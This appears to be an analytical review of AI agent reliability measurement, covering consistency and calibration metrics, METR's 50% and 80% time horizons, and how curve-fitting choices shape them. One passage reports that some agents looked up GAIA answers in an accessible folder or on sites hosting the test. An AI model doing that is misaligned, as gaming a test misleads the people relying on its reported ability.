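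Older figures can therefore mislead. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which uses the old formula, gives 0.77 for an agent with 83.1% accuracy, meaning that its five runs all agreed on 20 of the 26 tasks. That is close to Claude 3 Haiku's 0.76, but the new formula would give the stronger agent between 0.78 and 0.85. In their essay on the preprint, Rabanser and colleagues reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75%. The corrected averages over both tests range from 0.55 to 0.87.

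The new formula makes agents look too consistent when there are few runs. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success on every task, so its true score is zero. Three runs can't split evenly, so any task with mixed results scores 0.11 instead of zero. Some tasks will have three successes or three failures by luck and score 1. The average would be 0.33 with three runs and 0.20 with five.

On average, a score based on k runs understates inconsistency by 1/k. Correcting for this lowers Claude 3 Haiku's airline score from 0.76 to 0.64 and GPT-5.5's from 0.83 to 0.74. Rabanser and colleagues chose the formula to describe the runs they had observed, not to estimate what would happen over many more. That is reasonable, but it means scores from three runs can't be compared with scores from five.

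Chance matters at least as much on a test this small. With three runs per task, one more task with mixed results lowers the airline score by 0.034, half the difference between the scores of Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5.

The final version also fixed some leaks in GAIA. The correct answers had been in a folder that agents could open, and some agents had looked them up on websites that host copies of the test. Earlier GAIA scores may therefore overstate what the agents could do.

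### Are smaller models more consistent?

Princeton HAL reports that smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones, or more so, and suggests that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Part of this pattern comes from models that fail consistently. Claude 3 Haiku's outcome consistency on GAIA is 0.84, as high as the best models', but it answers only 12.9% of the questions correctly. Rabanser and colleagues also find that some models are more consistent on GAIA's hardest questions, probably because they nearly always fail them.

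Trajectory consistency favours weak models in a different way. According to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Methodology*, the metric compares only successful runs. Claude 3 Haiku succeeded at least twice on at most seven of the airline tasks, so its score depends on those, which were presumably easy. A stronger model's score includes harder tasks, which may have more routes to a correct result.

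It would be fairer to compare models with similar accuracy. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which the paper classes as an efficient model, and Gemini 3.1 Pro are within three points of each other in accuracy on both tests. Flash's outcome consistency on the airline tasks is 0.86 and Pro's is 0.79, a difference of two tasks. On GAIA they are almost equal, at 0.84 and 0.83. The smaller model may well be as consistent, but this is weak evidence that larger size itself makes models less consistent.

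### Confidence and accuracy

Predictability accounts for most of the rise in overall reliability. It rose from 0.43 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.82 for GPT-5.5, while consistency stayed at 0.72. But the Brier score rises with accuracy even if an agent gets no better at predicting its own failures. An agent that reported 90% confidence after every task would score 0.35 if it succeeded 20% of the time and 0.83 if it succeeded 80% of the time.

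The airline results are remarkably close to what such an agent would get.

| Model | Calibration | Calibration if always 90% confident | Predictability | Predictability if always 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

Most of the apparent progress on these tasks could therefore have come from accuracy rising toward the agents' overly high confidence. The paper also describes all agents as severely overconfident on the airline tasks, with modest improvements only in newer Claude models. The progress on GAIA looks more genuine. GPT-5.2 answered 33% of the questions correctly and had a calibration score of 0.81, whereas constant 90% confidence would have given it a score of 0.43.

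Discrimination is a better test of whether agents can detect their own failures. It is the probability that an agent reported higher confidence on a randomly chosen success than on a randomly chosen failure, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. An agent that always reports the same confidence scores 0.5, however accurate it is.

| Older and newer model | Airline | GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 | 0.57 to 0.72 | 0.80 to 0.76 |
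| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro | 0.67 to 0.57 | 0.75 to 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash | 0.53 to 0.52 | 0.77 to 0.57 |

Discrimination fell in five of the six comparisons. The newer models' airline scores rest on about 15 failed runs each, so those changes could be due to chance, but the fall for Gemini Flash on GAIA is large. Discrimination may have fallen because stronger models now solve the questions that used to look hard, and their remaining failures are difficult to recognise. Whatever the reason, Gemini 3.5 Flash's stated confidence on GAIA does little to show which answers are wrong, so a company could not rely on it to decide which cases to send to staff.

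### The case for a separate measure

Rabanser and colleagues respond to the objection that reliability is redundant because a good enough model will also be reliable. They agree that a perfect model would be consistent, but argue that current models are far from perfect and that researchers keep designing harder tests. Until models are perfect, two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. On GAIA, for example, GPT-5.2 and another agent had accuracies of 33% and 31% but outcome consistency of 0.58 and 0.73, so GPT-5.2 was much more likely to answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next.

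The Princeton researchers also list ways they could be wrong. Their choice of metrics is partly subjective, although they made it before running the experiments so that the results couldn't influence it. Very high accuracy might make unpredictable failures tolerable, though they think unsupervised high-stakes work would require accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%. Reliability could also be improving quickly, even if more slowly than accuracy. Extending the preprint's trend in a straight line would bring agents to 100% reliability in about three years. They doubt that forecast because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

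A reviewer on PREreview, a preprint review site, called the work important but questioned the equal weights in the overall score. A bank might care much more about harmful mistakes than about varying costs. The reviewer also doubted that agents' self-reported confidence can be trusted, objected to using one AI model to judge the harm done by another, and asked whether some of the twelve metrics overlap.

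Rabanser and colleagues reply that companies can choose their own weights and leave out metrics that don't suit them. A brainstorming tool, for instance, should give varied answers. They defend asking the agent how confident it is because most users can't see inside the models and have no other method. They concede that an AI judge has reliability problems of its own.

A stronger objection is that the metrics overlap with accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues describe them as independent of raw accuracy, but outcome consistency falls and then rises as accuracy increases, and the Brier score tends to rise throughout. The overall score combines these effects with robustness scores that were near their maximum from the start, so its slow rise is weak evidence that agents' reliability has lagged behind their ability.

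The finding on discrimination holds up better, since a more accurate agent doesn't automatically get a higher discrimination score. The mix of actions agents take on repeated runs also became slightly less consistent in all three pairs of models. Harder tasks may explain that, though, and a customer may not care how the agent reached the right result. The scores for success on repeated runs lag no more than the arithmetic predicts. The inconsistency is still considerable, with two runs of GPT-5.5 on the same GAIA question disagreeing at least a fifth of the time.

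## How the 50% and 80% horizons have grown

METR's time horizons allow a similar test on longer tasks. If the 80% horizon has grown more slowly than the 50% horizon, the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon should have risen from one model to the next. In the published figures, it rose from about 4 in early 2025 to about 10 a year later. Yet METR describes the trends at the two levels as very similar. Much of the disagreement is about how to fit a curve to a couple of hundred tasks.

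### Horizons by model

METR has used three sets of tasks: the original 170, the expanded 228, and the newer suite from November 2026. A model's horizon can differ between sets, so the table lists results for each set separately. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Tasks | Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 56 min (28 to 94 min) | about 15 min | 3.7 |
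| 170 | o3 (April 2025) | 1 h 34 min (48 min to 2 h 45 min) | 20 min | 4.7 |
| 170 | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 1 h 26 min (44 min to 2 h 24 min) | 20 min | 4.3 |
| 170 | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 h 17 min (1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min) | 25 min (8 to 65 min) | 5.5 |
| 228 | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 h 20 min (2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min) | 42 min | 7.6 |
| 228 | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 10.3 |
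| 228 | Claude Mythos Preview (spring 2026) | beyond the reliable range | – | – |
| November 2026 | Best public models | up to 27 h | – | – |

Most of the 50% horizons come from METR's release of the 228-task suite. The 80% horizons come from several sources. *tdko's Shortform*, a running log of METR's results on the forum LessWrong, records those of o3, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5. The post *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* quotes METR's figure of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a reply to that post, a METR researcher gave the figure of 42 minutes, apparently for Claude Opus 4.5 on the 228 tasks. The figure for Opus 4.6 follows from numbers METR published in its March 2026 note on modelling choices.

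The confidence intervals are wide. METR calculates them by repeatedly resampling task families, tasks and runs at random and refitting the curve each time. In a January 2026 METR note, the author put the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction and professed to have no idea whether Opus 4.5's true 50% horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

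The ratio of the two horizons is even less certain. If GPT-5's 50% horizon were exactly 2 hours 17 minutes, the interval for its 80% horizon would allow a ratio anywhere from about 2 to 17. The true range is probably narrower, because the two horizons tend to move together when METR resamples the tasks, but chance could still explain any single change from one row to the next in the last column.

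### Doubling times

For the 50% horizon, METR compared doubling times on its first two suites, with these results.

| Tasks | Models since 2019 | Since 2023 | Since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 165 days (129 to 211) | 109 days |
| 228 | 197 days | 131 days (107 to 161) | 89 days |

The choice of tasks changed the recent trend considerably. METR didn't rerun the oldest models on the new suite, so the 197-day figure is based partly on their old estimates. Among the models it did rerun, 50% horizons fell for the older ones and rose for the newer ones. Two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

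Other analyses give similar rates. The post that questions METR's trajectories found a doubling time of 4.3 months on the 228 tasks, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months. Kinniment and colleagues reported 3.6 months, or about 110 days, in November 2026.

Based on the first table, the 50% horizon grew roughly twelvefold in the little over 11 months between the releases of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, or about one doubling every 3.2 months. The 80% horizon grew less than fivefold, or about one doubling every 5.1 months. This comparison is rough because it uses two models and the first 80% horizon comes from the older suite, so the figures describe the reported results better than they measure a trend.

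The November 2026 reanalysis by ErnestScribbler supports the doubling time at the 50% level. Allowing for errors in the human completion times hardly changed the doubling time but widened the intervals around individual horizons by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether stronger people tended to attempt the harder tasks. If they did, those tasks look shorter than they should, and horizons have been growing faster than METR's chart shows. This bias would also affect the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons. The 50% horizon reaches the longest tasks first, so correcting their lengths upward would raise it before it raised the 80% horizon.

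### How both descriptions can fit the same data

The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon can grow even if the two trends are similar, as METR says they are. Suppose the 50% horizon doubles 12 times over six years, roughly the growth from a few seconds to half a day. If the ratio doubles once in that time, the 80% horizon doubles 11 times. Its doubling time is only 9% longer, a difference that would be hard to see on a chart covering the whole period.

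The same change would be easy to see over one year. If the 50% horizon doubled four times and the 80% horizon doubled three times, the 80% horizon's doubling time would be a third longer. Someone comparing the latest models could therefore see a lag that barely affects the long-run trend.

When GPT-5's results came out in August 2025, tdko observed that the best 80% horizon had risen only from 20 minutes to 25, and took this as strong evidence against forecasts of faster-than-exponential growth. When Claude Opus 4.6 joined METR's chart in February 2026, its 50% horizon was 14 hours 30 minutes and its 80% horizon was 1 hour 3 minutes, a ratio of almost 14.

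The original GPT-4, from March 2023, already had a fairly high ratio. On the same chart, its 80% horizon was 37 seconds, about a sixth of its 50% horizon. The ratios of 8 to 14 for the latest models may reflect how the models behave or how METR fitted the curve.

### The regularization error

Part of the ratio of 14 came from a mistake that METR corrected on March 3, 2026. Statistical software often adds a penalty for large coefficients, known as regularization, to stop a fit from following noise too closely. In METR's formula, one of the penalised coefficients was the slope, β. Instead of simply making the observed results as probable as possible, the software maximised

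C × (log-likelihood) − β²

where the log-likelihood measures how well the curve fits the results. METR had set C to 10, low enough for the penalty to matter, so every curve came out a little too flat. C is now 100,000, which leaves the penalty with no practical effect.

Flattening the curve of success rate against task length tilts it around the tasks that supply most of the data. A strong model's 50% horizon is longer than most tasks in the suite, so flattening raises the curve there and lengthens the 50% horizon. At shorter lengths, it lowers the curve and shortens the 80% horizon. According to METR, correcting for this cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. For Opus 4.6, the correction reduced the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon from almost 14 to about 10.

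However, the correction doesn't explain why the ratio rose. The mistake had lowered 80% horizons for all models, especially earlier ones. The 2025 ratios in the first table predate the correction, so they are probably too high as well. With corrected figures throughout, the rise to 10 might look larger.

### What failures on short tasks do to the curve

In its March 2026 note, METR also tested how much Opus 4.6's horizons depend on failures at easy tasks. It changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success and refitted the curve. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones.

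The curves implied by these horizons show why. The second column of figures assumes horizons of exactly nine hours and two hours.

| Task length | Predicted success, actual results | Predicted success, short failures removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98.0% | 99.7% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 96% |
| 2 hours | 74% | 80% |
| 8 hours | 56% | 53% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 25% |

The failures make the fitted curve shallower even for long tasks, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so results on the longest tasks do little to prevent this. METR found a large drop in the 50% horizon only for Opus 4.6, which was then the model closest to that limit.

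Removing the failures also cuts the ratio from about 10 to 4.5 or less, which is within the range of the 2025 models. So results on tasks under 15 minutes can account for the whole apparent rise, at least arithmetically.

METR then tried 11 other ways of relating success to task length. Some used curves that allow more failures on easy tasks, and others gave surprising results less weight or dropped the S-shaped formula. For recent models, these methods lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Both changes reduce the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon, but the largest changes may come from different methods.

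### One slope for all models

METR's one good way to choose among these alternatives was to leave out one family of tasks at a time, fit each curve to the rest, and check how well it predicted the missing results. Predictions were best when every model had the same slope. METR also tried moving each model's slope part of the way towards the average, and predictions kept improving the closer the slopes got to it.

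Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this in October 2026, and one of their tests evaluates estimates of the 80% horizon. It adds 0.8 to a method's penalty whenever an agent fails a task shorter than its estimated 80% horizon, and 0.2 whenever it succeeds on a longer one. At a length where the agent succeeds 80% of the time, the expected penalties for the two errors are equal (0.2 × 0.8 and 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16 each), so the correct horizon has the lowest expected penalty. Because results at a single level are noisy, they averaged the penalty over levels from 75% to 85%. The shared slope had a lower average penalty than METR's separate slopes under all three task weightings they tried.

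METR's figures imply that under the shared slope, Opus 4.6 would have a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 36 minutes, a ratio of 5.2. Every other model would have the same ratio, so the 80% horizon would add no information about reliability to the 50% horizon.

The success of the shared slope is better evidence that the ratio is noisy than that it has stayed constant. Estimating a separate slope for each model adds a lot of random error, so a shared slope could predict better even if the true slopes had become slightly shallower over time. A fairer test of the widening would let the slope change gradually with release date, which neither METR nor Nguyen and Fithian tried.

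### Errors in the task lengths

Errors in the recorded human times also flatten the curve. Suppose a task would take most experts two hours, but the only person who finished it needed 30 minutes. Agents that fail it are then counted as failing a 30-minute task. Other tasks have recorded times that are too long, so agents' successes on them make long tasks look easier than they are. Recorded times that are too short reduce the 80% horizon, while those that are too long increase the 50% horizon of models that can already do nearly the longest tasks in the suite.

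The longest recorded times are especially likely to be overestimates, because extreme values in noisy data are often partly due to error. To check this, METR treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. The 50% horizons of recent models fell by 10% to 15%, and the 80% horizons changed less.

METR also used SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". It added further random errors to the task lengths, refitted the curve on 200 data sets at each level of noise, and measured how the horizons changed. It then extrapolated back to estimate the horizons if the task lengths had no errors. The table shows this correction for Opus 4.6. The uncorrected horizons are approximate, worked back from METR's corrected ones.

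| Method | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Ratio after noise correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's current curve | 12.0 h | 70 min | 10.3 | 6.0 |
| Curve capped at 99.5% success | 11.2 h | 77 min | 8.8 | 5.0 |
| Weibull curve | 11.2 h | 68 min | 9.9 | 5.5 |
| Same slope for all models | 8.4 h | 96 min | 5.2 | 5.2 |

(The Weibull curve comes from the statistics of survival, with an agent's failure in the place of a death.)

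The four methods' estimates of Opus 4.6's ratio of 50% to 80% horizon differ by almost a factor of two before the correction, but all fall between 5 and 6 after it. With METR's current curve, the correction lowers the 50% horizon by 36% and raises the 80% horizon by only 9%. The high ratio may therefore be due more to an overestimated 50% horizon than to poor results at the 80% level.

METR found that the same correction hardly changed the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5 but consistently raised their 80% horizons, and it suggests an increase of perhaps 20%. An increase of that size would lower GPT-5's ratio of 50% to 80% horizon from 5.5 to 4.6. The ratio would then have risen from 4.6 to 6.0 between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, instead of from 5.5 to 10.3. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the corrected rise would put the 80% horizon about six weeks further behind the 50% horizon, compared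 with more than three months for the uncorrected rise.

METR warns against relying on these numbers. In its simulations, adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left Opus 4.6's 50% horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. The method also extrapolates into a range with no data. The 6.0 figure is therefore a rough estimate, but the direction of the correction follows from how errors flatten a curve.

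A few tasks can change the estimates as much as the choice of curve does. When METR used only the tasks it has kept private, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, and its ratio fell to about 8.4. Most of that fall came from leaving out the eight-hour machine learning problems, which are public. Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5 on several of these problems, and it succeeded on every run of one that Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them.

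### Disagreement about the level of the 80% horizon

Errors in task lengths also matter to the argument that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. The post *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reaches that conclusion by estimating how often an agent would succeed on a random task of a given length. By this method, the 80% horizon for what was apparently Claude Opus 4.5 was about 5 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 42 minutes. For a task of average difficulty for its length, the post's model gave an 80% horizon of about 110 minutes.

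In reply, METR's researcher argued that its curve already comes close to the random-task definition because it is fitted to all tasks of each length, hard and easy together. The statistician who works with METR said one reason for the post's very short horizons is that its model treats human times as exact. When an expert misjudges a task's length, the model counts the error as a real difference in difficulty. The post's author agreed that modelling the human times would probably narrow the gap between the two definitions.

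Depending on the definition they choose, careful analysts can put the same AI model's 80% horizon anywhere from a few minutes to more than an hour. The choice affects the growth rate much less, because in the post's model it multiplies every AI model's 80% horizon by about the same factor.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

All four 80% horizons from the 170-task suite lie between 15 and 25 minutes, within the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI models. METR's formula can't represent a flat stretch like this because it assumes each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by the same proportion.

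Suppose an agent has an 80% horizon of two minutes, and its success rate falls only to about 77% on 30-minute tasks. If a slightly better model raised the odds of success by 22% at every task length, it would succeed on 80% of 30-minute tasks, and the 80% horizon would grow fifteenfold. On a METR curve with GPT-5's slope, the odds would have to rise almost ninefold to produce the same growth.

An 80% horizon in this range is therefore very imprecise. In the example, success rates about one percentage point apart give horizons of 10 and 25 minutes. The difference between GPT-5's 25 minutes and o3's 20 may be little evidence of which model was more reliable, and the 2025 ratios are a weak baseline for measuring any later rise.

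The flat stretch doesn't explain why the ratio rose, though. In 2025 and early 2026, 80% horizons were passing through it while 50% horizons were already beyond it, which should have made the 80% horizon grow faster and the ratio fall. A curve that can't bend would miss most of this effect, which might be one reason METR's figures don't show it.

For the strongest models, Nguyen and Fithian's two bending curves nearly coincide with the straight-line, shared-slope fit. The horizon estimates changed most for six models with 50% horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

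### Are the failures on short tasks real unreliability?

Someone who depends on an agent might object to this smoothing. Opus 4.6 failed some tasks that take people less than 15 minutes, regardless of which curve is fitted to the results. A measure of reliability should at least reflect an agent's failures on tasks that ought to be easy.

The objection is right about the failures, and METR didn't propose deleting them. It altered the data to test how sensitive the curve is. But the failures affect METR's curve in a misleading way. They shorten the 80% horizon, as they arguably should, but they also lengthen Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by about three hours. An agent that got worse at easy tasks could therefore appear to have become more capable at long ones, and both changes would raise the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon.

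If the fitted curve has a ceiling below 100%, an occasional failure on a one-minute task doesn't make it much shallower elsewhere. METR's version caps predicted success at 99.5%, on the assumption that there is always some chance of a slip. METR based the cap loosely on research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time. Opus 4.6's ratio is still 8.8 with this curve, so slips at that rate explain only a small part of the high ratio, though a lower ceiling might explain more.

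There is also some evidence that Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is about right as it stands. One of METR's methods assumes no particular formula and estimates success at each length mainly from tasks of similar length, so failures on one-minute tasks should have little influence on its 80% horizon. That horizon, worked back from METR's corrected figure, is about 1 hour 7 minutes, almost the same as METR's 1 hour 10 minutes. This supports the view that the 50% horizon is less trustworthy than the 80% horizon.

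Some recorded failures, however, are not the agent's fault. A commenter in tdko's log noted that GPT-5's 50% horizon could have been 161 minutes instead of 137 without spurious failures. Faulty tasks matter most at short lengths, where real failures are rare. The best remedy would be to read the failed runs and publish the success rate on short tasks alongside the two horizons. A company could then see how often an agent fails at easy work without inferring it from the slope of a curve.

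### The newest models

By mid-2026, the 228-task suite could no longer measure the best models. METR added its warning about horizons above 16 hours on the day it added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, so a ratio for that model would mean little. In June, METR (2026) ran the newer Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but couldn't find one. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, though it still occasionally misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks. METR judged the advance to be roughly on trend.

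The newer suite extends the range, and Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the best public models have 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. If the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon is 5.2, as the shared slope implies, the 80% horizon is about 5.2 hours. If the ratio is 10.3, as on METR's curve for Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is about 2.6 hours. The two estimates differ by one doubling, which takes less than four months at the current pace.

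Longer tasks may make the ratio harder to measure. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that most human times in the new suite are estimates, whereas experts estimated fewer than a third of those in the 228-task suite. Relying more on estimates would flatten the fitted curves and could raise the ratio even if agents had become no less reliable. Nguyen and Fithian add that difficulty might not keep rising steadily beyond the present range. If it levelled off again among tasks of several days, the ratio could temporarily rise again.

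## Why agents fail at tasks they can do

On *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69% of its runs. It solved 87% of the tasks at least once in eight runs, but only 44% all eight times. About 58% of its failed runs were on tasks it solved at least once, so those failures need an explanation other than a lack of ability.

### Where the variation comes from

Runs can differ because of rounding as well as the random choice of words. Providers usually process many users' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch can change the order in which the chips add numbers. A different order can change how the sums are rounded, so the same request can produce slightly different word probabilities at busy and quiet times. Simulated customers, slow tools and changing websites also make runs differ.

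Bjarnason and colleagues removed some of these causes. They tested three models in two harnesses on 500 coding tasks that involve no simulated user. They used both each model's recommended temperature and temperature 0, where the software always picks the most likely word. They ran each set-up ten times on every task, for a total of 60,000 runs.

The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the set-up. Temperature 0 didn't reduce the variation for any model in either harness, and sometimes increased it. Rounding and small differences in the environment apparently still made the runs differ.

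When average scores vary by only a few points between runs, results on individual tasks vary much more, because the tasks a run gains often offset the tasks it loses. If tasks vary independently, a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs of 500 tasks means that two runs have different outcomes on about 22% of the tasks. GPT-4o's outcomes differed between runs about as often on the retail tasks in τ-bench, where another model played the customer. Agents can therefore be very inconsistent even without a simulated customer, but this comparison doesn't show whether simulated customers add to the inconsistency, because the models and tasks also differ.

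Runs also diverge early. For DeepSWE-preview in the simpler harness, the first difference typically came at the fifth token (a word or part of a word) at the recommended temperature and at the 56th at temperature 0, which is still very early in the run.

In one example, Qwen3-32B was run twice at temperature 0 on a task to change how Django, a tool for building websites, steps through pages of results. The first 93 tokens of the two runs were identical. One run then planned to search for the relevant piece of code, searched a single file and later put the new code in the wrong place. The other planned to check the source code more generally, searched a whole directory, looked at the code more carefully and solved the task.

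Bjarnason and colleagues argue that small early differences cascade in this way. That is plausible, but the timing alone is weak evidence for it, because nearly all pairs of runs differ early, including pairs that both succeed. To show that the choice of search caused the failure, they would have to restart the agent many times after each of the two searches and compare the success rates.

Random variation seems to matter mainly on tasks where an agent could easily choose either an approach that works or one that doesn't. On most other tasks, repeated runs end the same way. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of METR's sets of runs, every run had the same outcome.

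### A constant chance of failure

Long tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple model of this, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, as measured by the time a skilled person would need. Its success rate then falls like the radioactivity of a decaying substance, and the 50% horizon, h, is its half-life. For a task of length t,

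success rate = (1/2)^(t/h)

An agent with a one-hour half-life succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do a day's work might not manage two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of completing each day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both.

To find the horizon for any success rate q, set the formula equal to q and solve for t:

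t = h × log q / log(1/2)

The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, because log 0.8 / log 0.5 is 0.322. For 99%, the ratio is 0.0145, so the horizon is about 1/69 of the 50% horizon. Each additional nine of reliability divides the horizon by about ten, so the 99.9% horizon is about 1/690 of the 50% horizon.

The model therefore predicts that the 50% horizon is 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon. When Ord wrote, METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of about 4, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Later ratios, such as GPT-5's 5.5, fit less well, and even the noise-corrected estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 are between 5 and 6. Agents do worse than a constant failure rate would predict on tasks shorter than their 50% horizon, and better on longer ones.

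### What a declining failure rate would mean

Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to change during a task:

success rate = e^(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the overall length scale and κ sets the shape. The failure rate is constant if κ is 1, rises through the task if κ is above 1, and falls if κ is below 1. Hamilton estimated κ to be below 1 for every model. Because of these estimates, Ord gave up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026.

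Ord puts κ at about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for people. Read literally, a value of 0.6 means that an agent's failure rate an hour into a task is about a fifth of its rate after the first minute. That could happen if agents often misunderstand a task or pick a bad approach at the start, but usually finish when they avoid these early mistakes.

With a κ of 0.6, the 50% horizon is 6.6 times as long as the 80% horizon. Ord also notes that as models improved, κ changed little while the failure rate fell at every point in the task. If that continues, both horizons will grow at the same rate, so the decline in failure rate over the course of a task in Hamilton's fit is not evidence that the 80% horizon is falling further behind the 50% horizon.

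Ord had already raised another explanation for the shape of the curve in a 2025 footnote. Some tasks may be harder per minute than others. Suppose the failure rate is constant within every task, but half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of eight hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes.

| Task length | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 25% | 58% |
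| 2 hours | 84% | 6% | 45% |

If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, an average success rate of 58% at one hour would mean 34% at two hours, but the actual average is 45%. The failure rate seems to decline because the agent fails most of the hard tasks early, leaving mostly runs on easy tasks.

Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that this problem is general. If METR's curve has a slope of 1 or less, as it does for most recent models on the expanded suite, exactly the same curve can result from failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise within each task. More data of the same kind wouldn't tell them apart.

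Repeated runs can help show whether failure rates change within a task, because two attempts at a one-hour task resemble one attempt at a two-hour task of the same kind. In the table's example, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed is 84% for easy tasks and 6% for hard ones. The average, 45%, equals the success rate on two-hour tasks. The chance of two successes would be lower than the success rate at twice the length if failure rates declined within each task, and higher if they rose.

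By the same logic, if failure rates are constant, the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time should be four times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría's analysis of METR's data, in which it was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter on average. This suggests that failure rates rise during a task, the opposite of what Hamilton's curve seems to show.

Zhao's own analysis found no evidence of a declining rate. On METR's original suite, estimates for each of the five strongest models pointed to a rising rate. The evidence from the expanded suite was weaker. When Zhao compared only runs done at different times, to avoid shared technical problems, three of five models had clearly rising rates. When the analysis included only tasks on which METR had timed people, none of the ten models had a clearly rising rate.

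Even a clear result could mean either that an agent makes more mistakes as a task goes on or that longer tasks are harder from the start. Zhao tested the second possibility with a small model, Qwen3-8B, on chains of simple arithmetic. Each step multiplied the previous answer by a number from one list and added a number from another. The chains had either 24 or 48 steps, and the first 24 were identical.

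The model got all of the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short chains, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long ones. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. The effect was larger in a second model, gpt-oss-20b, with chains of 48 and 96 steps. These were arithmetic problems, not agent tasks, so the size of the effect may differ for agents. But Ord's and Hamilton's interpretations both assume that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task with another hour added, and this result undermines that assumption.

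### How far apart the predictions are at 99%

The choice between these curves matters little near the 50% horizon. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found that constant-rate decay and METR's curve ranked models similarly on mathematical programming problems and gave roughly similar horizons. METR found that the Weibull curve predicted held-out results about as well as its own curve did.

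At 99% success, the same choice matters a lot. The table applies four curves to an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the highest that Kinniment and colleagues reported for public models. The slopes come from earlier models, so the results are illustrations, not estimates for any particular agent.

| Assumed curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes |
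| METR's curve, same slope for all models | 5.2 hours | 7 minutes |
| Weibull curve, κ = 0.6 | 4.1 hours | 84 seconds |
| METR's curve, slope for Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.6 hours | 43 seconds |

The 80% horizons differ by a factor of about three and the 99% horizons by a factor of 33. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 is about a year and a half of progress. Ord reports that Hamilton's Weibull fit gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's type of curve implies, and calls horizons at this reliability level "deeply uncertain".

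All four curves also assume that success approaches 100% as tasks get shorter, which would be wrong if agents occasionally fail easy tasks. A company that needs 99% success on ten-minute jobs would learn more from running several hundred of them than from extending any of these curves.

### Noticing and repairing mistakes

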